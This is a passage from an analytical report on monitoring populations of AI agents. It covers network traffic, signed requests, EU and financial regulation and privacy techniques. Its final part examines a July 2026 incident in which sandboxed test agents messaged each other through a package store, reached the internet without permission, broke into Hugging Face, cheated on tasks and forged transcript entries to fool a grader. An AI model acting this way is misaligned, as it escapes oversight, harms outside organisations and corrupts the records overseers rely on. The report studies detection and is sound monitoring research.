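The signal is much stronger on a machine that has no reason to contact an AI company. If a payroll server that has never contacted one starts sending requests every few seconds, its owner should investigate, however small the volume. This works because the owner knows what the server is for. An outsider usually doesn't, and is also unlikely to see the traffic. The study claims that this kind of monitoring needs no privileged access. But it also describes the method as close to signals intelligence, and its semi-open tier is for traces that require access to a network or platform.

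The inference provider sees every request that reaches it, but an unauthorised agent may look like any other paying customer. Some providers also let business customers turn off logging of what their agents send and receive.

Monitoring traffic to model providers misses models that are run locally. Several interviewees were not very worried about these, and one described models that run on hardware costing under $5,000 as "really not that smart". But a company or a well-funded criminal group could buy or rent eight chips and run a model that anyone can download. If it rented them, the cloud host would see the agent's reasoning only as one more customer's activity. Monitoring traffic to providers is therefore a sensible precaution for a network's owner and may catch an agent that makes no effort to hide, but it is a poor way to observe a whole population.

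Another interviewee thought it would be "futile" to look for technical differences between agents and people, since both increasingly use the same devices and browsers. The interviewee advised watching for harmful behaviour, whoever is responsible. That is reasonable for a company defending its network, but it doesn't help anyone count agents or tell whether they act together.

### Identifiers and signed requests

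Agents could also identify themselves. In *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), Chan and colleagues assessed agent identifiers, which would let a service know whether it is dealing with an agent and which one. Unlike watermarks, which mark only text, images or sound, identifiers would also cover an agent's use of tools and services. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (2024) adds that identifiers could show which developer is accountable and give outside researchers something to analyse.

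Web Bot Auth, a draft internet standard, provides part of this. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, describe a method that would work like this on the Lisbon trip:

1. The company that supplies the agent creates a private key, which it keeps secret, and publishes a matching public key at a web address.
2. When the agent requests a page, its software uses the private key to sign the name of the flight site, the time and an expiry time. The request includes the signature and the web address.
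3. The flight site fetches the public key from that address, or uses a saved copy, and checks that it matches the signature.

A valid signature proves that someone with the private key signed those details. This answers fewer questions than a site owner might hope:

| Question | What the site can conclude |
|---|---|
| Is this the same sender as yesterday? | Yes, in the sense that both requests carry signatures from keys at the same address |
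| Who operates the agent? | Unknown, since anyone with a website can publish keys |
| Did the traveller approve this booking? | Unknown |
| Did the agent send this exact request? | Not necessarily, since someone may have copied the signature |
| Is a visitor without a signature a person? | Unknown |

A signature can be copied because it needs to cover little more than the name of the site. Anyone who intercepts such a signature can attach it to a different request to the same site until it expires, and Meunier and Major recommend that it expire within 24 hours. An agent can prevent most of this reuse by also signing the page address and the content of the request, but the draft does not require it.

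The draft also has no way to cancel a stolen key immediately. The owner can remove the key from its web address, but sites that have saved a copy may accept it until they refresh that copy, which in the draft's example could take a day. An observer who treated every signature as proof of origin would blame the key's owner for whatever the thief did in the meantime.

Signatures could also cause what looks like a correlated failure among agents. If the web address that holds a company's keys goes offline, sites without a saved copy of the keys can't identify any of that company's agents. Thousands of agents might then have problems at unrelated websites in the same hour, even though the agents themselves were working normally.

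The most useful feature for a service graph is that an agent can present the same address at every site, so several sites could match their records. But the address may represent a whole company, and then the graph can't separate that company's agents, as with a shared network address. Separate keys for each user would fix this, but Meunier and Major warn that they would also let sites track people. A dishonest operator can also abandon its address and set up another.

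Companies have begun adopting the standard, though it is unfinished. According to *web-bot-auth*, a guide to the protocol, OpenAI signs the requests of its Operator agent, Google is experimenting with signatures, and Cloudflare, Amazon and Vercel can check signatures. Raman's *AWS Just Backed Signed Bot Traffic. Here's How HTTP Message Signatures Work* describes a trial in Amazon's browser for agents. The guide gives 30 April 2026 as the deadline for submitting the specifications for approval, but the working group's first draft is dated 1 September. These announcements don't give the share of agents' requests that are signed, which an observer would need to know before relying on signatures to count agents.

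The companies that check signatures also gain influence over who can use the web. Crawlbase (2026) notes that Cloudflare added signatures to its programme for approved bots on 1 July 2025, the same day it began blocking AI crawlers by default and started a trial of charging them for access. One of the draft's two editors works for Cloudflare and the other for Google.

### Legal powers

One expert told Bollinger and colleagues that companies were "deeply unlikely" to share safety data voluntarily, and that regulation was the only realistic way to obtain it. The European Commission's current text of *Article 72* of the EU's AI Act already requires a company that puts a high-risk AI system on the market to collect and analyse data on its performance throughout its lifetime. Where relevant, the company must also analyse how the system interacts with other AI systems, which under *Recital 155*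 include other devices and software.

The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the obligations for high-risk systems, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). But Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* reports that Article 72 has applied since 2 August to high-risk systems covered by one group of EU product laws. This monitoring is meant to check compliance with requirements elsewhere in the Act, so if Digital Policy Alert is right, some companies may already have to monitor their compliance with requirements that do not yet apply.

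Companies will also have to wait for instructions on monitoring plans. The Future of Life Institute's *Chapter IX* prints the old and new versions of the article. The old version required the Commission to adopt a legal act with a template for the plans by 2 February 2026. The new one calls for guidance, including a template, by 2 September 2027.

Article 72 is of limited help in observing populations of agents, because it doesn't require suppliers to combine their data or give them to researchers. The supplier of a high-risk system that schedules hospital treatment might notice that 300 patients' agents asked for the same appointment within a minute, but not that the same agents had done this at five other hospitals with different systems. Agents that book holidays or post on forums probably fall outside the high-risk category. The article also isn't a general permission to pool records,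 because EU law on personal data and confidential communications still applies.

Financial regulators have a more developed list of things to count. The Financial Stability Board coordinates the work of national financial authorities. Its *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) proposes indicators of adoption, such as the share of institutions that use AI for a given purpose. It also proposes indicators of dependence on suppliers, including the share of AI applications that come from outside and the number of critical services that rely on a single supplier.

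British surveys cited by the FSB suggest that this dependence is growing. Outside suppliers implemented 33 per cent of AI uses in UK financial services in 2024, up from 17 per cent in 2022. The three most common model suppliers accounted for 44 per cent of those that institutions named, up from 18 per cent.

Such figures can be too low if they leave out indirect dependence. Suppose 24 of 40 banks buy a critical AI service from one inference provider, and ten others buy from software vendors that use the same provider. A survey that asks only about direct suppliers would find 60 per cent of the banks exposed to an outage at that provider, but the true share is 85 per cent. The FSB therefore recommends tracing suppliers' suppliers as well, though it considers them among the hardest parts of the supply chain to assess.

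The FSB also proposes counting how many institutions use each popular model. Outsiders usually lack this information when they try to rule out a common cause. If 30 banks' agents sell the same bond at the same time, a regulator would want to know whether all 30 run on one model.

However, an annual survey can't show that the banks sold together. Fewer than half of the authorities that responded to the FSB's own survey collect data annually, and none collects it more often. The FSB adds that no direct measure of interactions between AI models is currently available. Regulators could get closer to one by combining survey answers with trading records like those used in the study of the flash crash. Few other observers could get data on both the model and the actions of each agent.

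### What an agent's records reveal about its user

If a woman's agent contacts a fertility clinic, a divorce lawyer and a letting agency in one week, anyone who sees this part of the service graph could learn a lot about her without reading any messages.

Removing her name would not protect her for long. In the earlier population of 100,000 agents, each agent uses 50 of 10,000 equally popular services. If a colleague knows three of the services her agent used, the expected number of other agents that used all three is about 0.01, so the colleague could almost certainly find her agent's record and read the other 47 services on it. Popular services would reveal less, but the obscure services that are most useful for linking agents are also the most useful for identifying their users.

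Researchers can avoid this risk by studying agents on test tasks that involve no real users. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* mentions that researchers have done this with agents' logs. But test tasks can't show what a real population is doing. Observers of real agents can reduce the risk in several ways, all of which make some patterns harder to detect.

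Aggregation means publishing totals, such as the number of agents that used each service, instead of a record for each agent. Totals are enough to measure machine share and detect large bursts of activity or failure, but they can hide a small group. In the same population, the average service has 500 users, with a standard deviation of about 22. If 20 agents under one operator all use the same six services, each of those services has about 520 users, which is within normal variation. In the full graph, the cluster would stand out because the shared services would link all 20 agents to each other.

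Deleting records quickly limits how much anyone can steal or misuse, but it also removes patterns that take time to appear. For example, the earlier test of whether an agent depends on a provider used six outages. OpenAI has about eight outages a month, so an observer who deletes records after a week would usually have only two. An agent that is silent in 20 per cent of hours has a 4 per cent chance of being silent during both, so the test would wrongly flag about 4,000 of every 100,000 agents that don't depend on the provider. Investigations can also start late. In July 2026, OpenAI traced an attack on Hugging Face to its own agents about a week after the attack had ended. An observer can reduce the loss by keeping a short summary, such as the number of outages during which each agent was silent, and deleting everything else.

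Added noise protects people whose agents appear in published totals. Under differential privacy, the data holder adds a random number to each count so that nobody can tell with much confidence whether a particular agent is in it. The parameter ε sets the strength of the protection. If ε is 0.5, any published result is at most e^0.5, or about 1.65, times as likely with the agent in the data as without it. The holder can achieve this with noise from a Laplace distribution with a scale of 1/ε, which has a standard deviation of √2/ε, or about 2.8.

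This hardly affects a count of 500, but it can hide a small co-action episode. A service with no visitors would appear to have five or more with probability ½e^(−5/2), or 4.1 per cent. Among 10,000 such services, about 410 would do so, and a real group of five would be hard to distinguish from them.

Frequent publication makes the problem worse. If a service publishes a count every hour, an agent may appear in all 24 daily counts, which together reveal more about it than any one count. To give the agent's whole day the same protection, the simplest method makes the noise 24 times as large, with a standard deviation of about 68. A single daily total would need noise with a standard deviation of 2.8, but it would not show when the agents acted.

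The data holder can also do the analysis itself and release only the answer. For example, a researcher could send an inference provider a list of 40 suspicious accounts and ask how many share a payment card. The provider could reply "38" without naming anyone. This loses less detail than the other methods, because the analysis can use complete records.

The drawback is that the researcher has to trust the answer. Without seeing the data or the program, they are unlikely to find a mistake like the one in Murtuza's first test of the German wiki, and a provider may be reluctant to report that its own agents are causing trouble. The researcher could test the provider's analysis by opening 20 accounts under one operator and seeing whether it links them, but this would not show how well it finds operators who are trying to hide.

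Analysis by one holder also misses any pattern spread across several holders' data. Encrypted matching lets two companies count the agents that appear in both their records without exchanging the full lists. But both companies must use the same identifier for each agent, and a signed request may identify only the company that supplied the agent.

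## The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face as a test

In July 2026, OpenAI and Hugging Face each held part of the record of the same attack, but they did not realise this until four days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack. It is a rare case of unauthorised coordination in which investigators could later read what the agents had written to each other. It can therefore be used to check what each measurement would have shown, and when.

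The attack grew out of a test in which OpenAI used a set of tasks called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each in its own sandbox and meant to work alone. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 of them exchanged over 70,000 messages and files through a shared service between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700 joined the attack. Roughly 95 per cent ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. The three investigators, two from the research organisation METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their account, but they state that nothing important to their conclusions is missing except where noted.

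The shared service was a store of software packages that the agents could install. In its own technical report, OpenAI dates the first messages there to two months before the attack:

| Date | Event | Who noticed at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves a request for other agents in the store | Nobody, as far as the reports show |
| About 26 May | An agent uses the messages and reaches the internet without permission | A team at OpenAI |
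| 27 June | Agents scan OpenAI's research network | OpenAI's monitoring tool, but on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 4–5 July | Heavy use by agents makes the store unavailable | OpenAI, which rebuilds the store |
| 8 July | Agents in a new round of tests start exchanging messages | Nobody, as far as the reports show |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems | Hugging Face |
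| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an attack by an unknown AI system | |
| 19 July | Agents behave unusually inside OpenAI's network | OpenAI's monitoring tool |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its agents were probably responsible | |

A lack of signals was only part of the problem. By 27 June, responders had worked out that agents were using the store as a message board, but OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not see the significance of this in early July.

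### Many agents writing to one store

An ordinary projection of the service graph would have been useless, because every agent had a legitimate reason to use the store. A graph of who wrote and who read each entry, like the one for the coding teams' files, would have been much more informative. An agent that installs software mainly needs to read, so an entry that one agent wrote and dozens of others read would be unusual, although some ordinary requests also leave new entries. Neither report mentions anyone building such a graph, so its value is an inference, but the documented activity was certainly large enough to show up in one. In the first three hours of the main message board, 53 agents posted 1,188 messages, or about 66 every ten minutes. A rule that looked for five agents writing to the same part of the store within ten minutes would very probably have raised an alarm that night,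 more than two days before the agents first obtained data from Hugging Face's systems, early on 11 July. The same rule applied to reading would have raised alarms constantly, because many agents need the same popular packages.

Until early July, many of OpenAI's research agents shared one login for the store, so even this graph would have shown them as one very busy user unless the observer had another identifier, such as each sandbox's network address.

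One agent was also central to the messages. Wijk and colleagues estimate that this agent, PHASEONE[big], sent about 10 per cent of all assignments on the board while it was active. Of 30 agents they picked at random, nine had received work that came from it directly or through others. Because the sample is so small, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 15 to 49 per cent. PHASEONE[big] became a hub without anyone at OpenAI appointing it. In Destefanis and Aste's experiments, by contrast, naming an agent as coordinator did not make it a hub.

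### How the attack spread

On 11 July, the share of the board's active agents taking part in the attack rose from about 20 per cent to over 90 per cent. Wijk and colleagues could read the agents' reasoning, which shows that they joined the attack after reading about it on the board.

Timing alone would have been weaker evidence. OpenAI launched more agents on 10 and 11 July, so activity would have risen somewhat even if no agent had recruited another. Agents with impossible tasks were also more likely to find the board and to look for ways to cheat, which could make reading the board seem more influential than it was. An observer could have dealt with both problems by comparing agents that had read the board with agents that had not, where both had the same task and started in the same batch. The reports contain no such comparison, although several agents had identical tasks.

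At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large fraction of the agents on the board stopped at once, including the most important coordinators of the attack. The agents probably did not coordinate this. Wijk and colleagues think some external process ended the runs, because agents from two batches with different starting times stopped together and the researchers saw no discussion of it beforehand. An outside observer might have mistaken the simultaneous stop for a planned withdrawal.

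Measuring how regularly any one agent acted would have added little, since everyone knew that the store's users were machines. The transcripts did not include the times of individual actions, so the investigators had to reconstruct them, but the entries in the store had timestamps.

### Tasks that no model had solved

OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks (22 per cent) had never been solved by any model. Yet these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Relative to their number, the unsolved tasks came up about 47 times as often as the others.

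Shared failure was therefore a good guide to which agents were likely to coordinate, though it did not show that they had. The agents shared failures because many of the test's tasks were impossible to complete in the intended way. An observer with limited time could have started with the agents assigned to those tasks.

A sudden shared success would have been much stronger evidence. Within hours, agents on the board had worked out how to produce the secret answers to their tasks without doing the work. Even a few correct answers to tasks that no model had solved would have been hard to explain by chance. But the agents wrongly believed that a grader would read their transcripts and disqualify them, so they looked for ways to deceive it. OpenAI still counted 198 unsolved tasks in its August report, which suggests that scores never jumped.

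Some agents also risked their own tasks to gather information for other agents, and Wijk and colleagues describe several that crashed or ended their own runs this way. This would hardly have affected the overall success rate, because an agent that gives up an impossible task would have failed it anyway. A record of how each run ended might have shown more crashes than usual, but the reports do not include those figures.

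### Storage and network traffic

Only machines used the store, so machine share would have been 100 per cent before, during and after the incident. Unusual consumption was a better signal, and the outage on 4 July is a documented example.

OpenAI started again with an empty store on 6 July. When it copied the part used for the main board on 20 July, that part held about 20 million files and directories, or about 1.4 million for each day. Only about 1.2 million of these entries began with the marker that agents put on their messages, and most of those were fragments of files. Roughly 63,000 were ordinary messages, about 0.3 per cent of the total. Most of the 18.8 million entries without the marker also seemed to be related to cheating, so a count of entries could have revealed misuse of the store, but it would have been of little use for detecting whether the agents were talking to each other.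 Neither report gives the store's normal growth, so it is unclear how early such a count would have looked abnormal.

The agents' use of computing power would probably have looked normal. OpenAI had given some of them budgets large enough to run for days, so their use would have counted as declared internal use and left little unexplained.

A connection to the outside world was a clearer sign. OpenAI lists a successful one at 00:06 UTC on 8 July, about three days before the first breach at Hugging Face. One connection from a sandbox that should have none is enough to justify an investigation, as with the payroll server that has no reason to contact an AI company. The monitoring system would need a record of which sandboxes were allowed to use the web, because some of OpenAI's research tasks had that permission.

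### Altered transcripts

Wijk and colleagues found clear evidence that at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, or roughly 7 per cent, contained one or more false entries. Every case they found was a small, obvious test, but they warn that they could have missed subtler changes. Nearly all the transcripts came from agents that had used the message board or shown signs of taking part in the intrusion, so the figure does not apply to the tens of thousands of agents in the wider test. At least 20 per cent of the agents showed a clear interest in tampering. In the cases examined, they aimed to deceive the automatic grader, not people.

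OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with the false entries in the transcripts OpenAI gave the investigators. The two could be consistent if graders and monitors use a different record, but neither report explains the discrepancy.

A second record, kept outside the agents' reach, can expose a false transcript. Suppose a transcript shows an agent doing nothing at 14:02, but the store's log shows that its sandbox uploaded a file at that moment. An investigator would need both records to notice the conflict. Wijk and colleagues compared two records by picking 100 messages from the board and searching the transcripts for the actions that had written them. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts were responsible for well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity.

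The store was only partly protected from the agents, who gained administrator access to it in June and again on 13 July. The investigators saw agents try to change or delete messages on the board. They saw no attempt succeed, but could not rule out that some had. It would be safer to send a copy of each log entry straight to a machine that the agents could not write to.

Another advantage of simple counts over transcripts is that people can read them without an AI model. The transcripts were so long that Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, and used about $400,000 worth of computing credits. The agents made mistakes that the investigators did not catch for some time, and they could not rule out that the model had misled them.

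### What the victim could see

OpenAI ran the agents and hosted the store, so it had nearly everything it needed to detect the coordination before the attack. JFrog, which develops the store's software, probably saw none of the activity because it did not host this copy.

| Vantage point | Documented signals | Inferred signals |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's research network | Alerts on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July | Sandboxes connecting to the internet without permission, from 8 July |
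| The shared store | An outage on 4 July, and messages with their times | Many agents writing entries that others read, from 8 July |
| Hugging Face | Security signals that together revealed an intrusion | Unusual account and data requests, from 10 July |

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company's monitoring system found the intrusion by correlating several signals. The attack took place mostly over a weekend, and the company has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach staff within minutes on any day. The change suggests that alerts were slow to reach staff that weekend, although the disclosure does not say so.

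Hugging Face could recognise the behaviour as an attack by AI agents, but on 16 July it still did not know which model they used. The agents had worked through public services and a computer belonging to another company's customer, so much of what reached Hugging Face did not come directly from OpenAI. Some requests on 10 July came from an OpenAI server, and Hugging Face rejected them as automated. Their origin alone would have been weak evidence, because OpenAI was also an ordinary customer.

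The same indirect route made the attackers hard to count. In its later timeline, quoted at length in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the company refers to "the agent", although about 700 took part, and concludes that the aim was to steal the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues, who could read the agents' reasoning, think the main aim was to learn how the grader worked.

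Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions, partly from logs it recovered from the outside computer. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* dates 4,914 of them to 9 and 10 July. More than a quarter of the recorded actions therefore came before the first confirmed breach of Hugging Face's systems, and the company's own logs would have contained few of them.

The two companies found the connection by comparing details. On 20 July, OpenAI discovered access credentials for Hugging Face among files that its agents had stored with a third company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials after the attack, and in its own investigation it had found the same storage account and the name of OpenAI's package store. If the companies had exchanged these identifiers on 16 July, they might have identified the source several days earlier, but only if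 OpenAI had already found the files.

### Why one case gives no false-alarm rate

This incident contains no harmless cases, so it cannot give a false-alarm rate. To estimate one for the five-agent rule, OpenAI would have to apply the rule to many test runs in which the agents did not coordinate.

One success is also too little evidence to estimate the detection rate well. Even if the rule had been fixed in advance, catching one attack out of one would be compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a detection rate as low as 5 per cent. The success is weaker evidence still if the rule was chosen after reading about the attack, because it is easy to find a threshold that the known culprits would have crossed.

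What the alarm is meant to predict also matters. An alarm for messages between agents would have gone off in May and correctly detected unauthorised communication. But staff who expected it to warn of an attack on another company might have dismissed it as false weeks before the attack.

OpenAI says its current system for monitoring agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, but it does not say how often the system interrupts harmless work. OpenAI now expects its staff to pause the activity behind a serious alert unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, so even a modest false-alarm rate could stop a lot of legitimate research.
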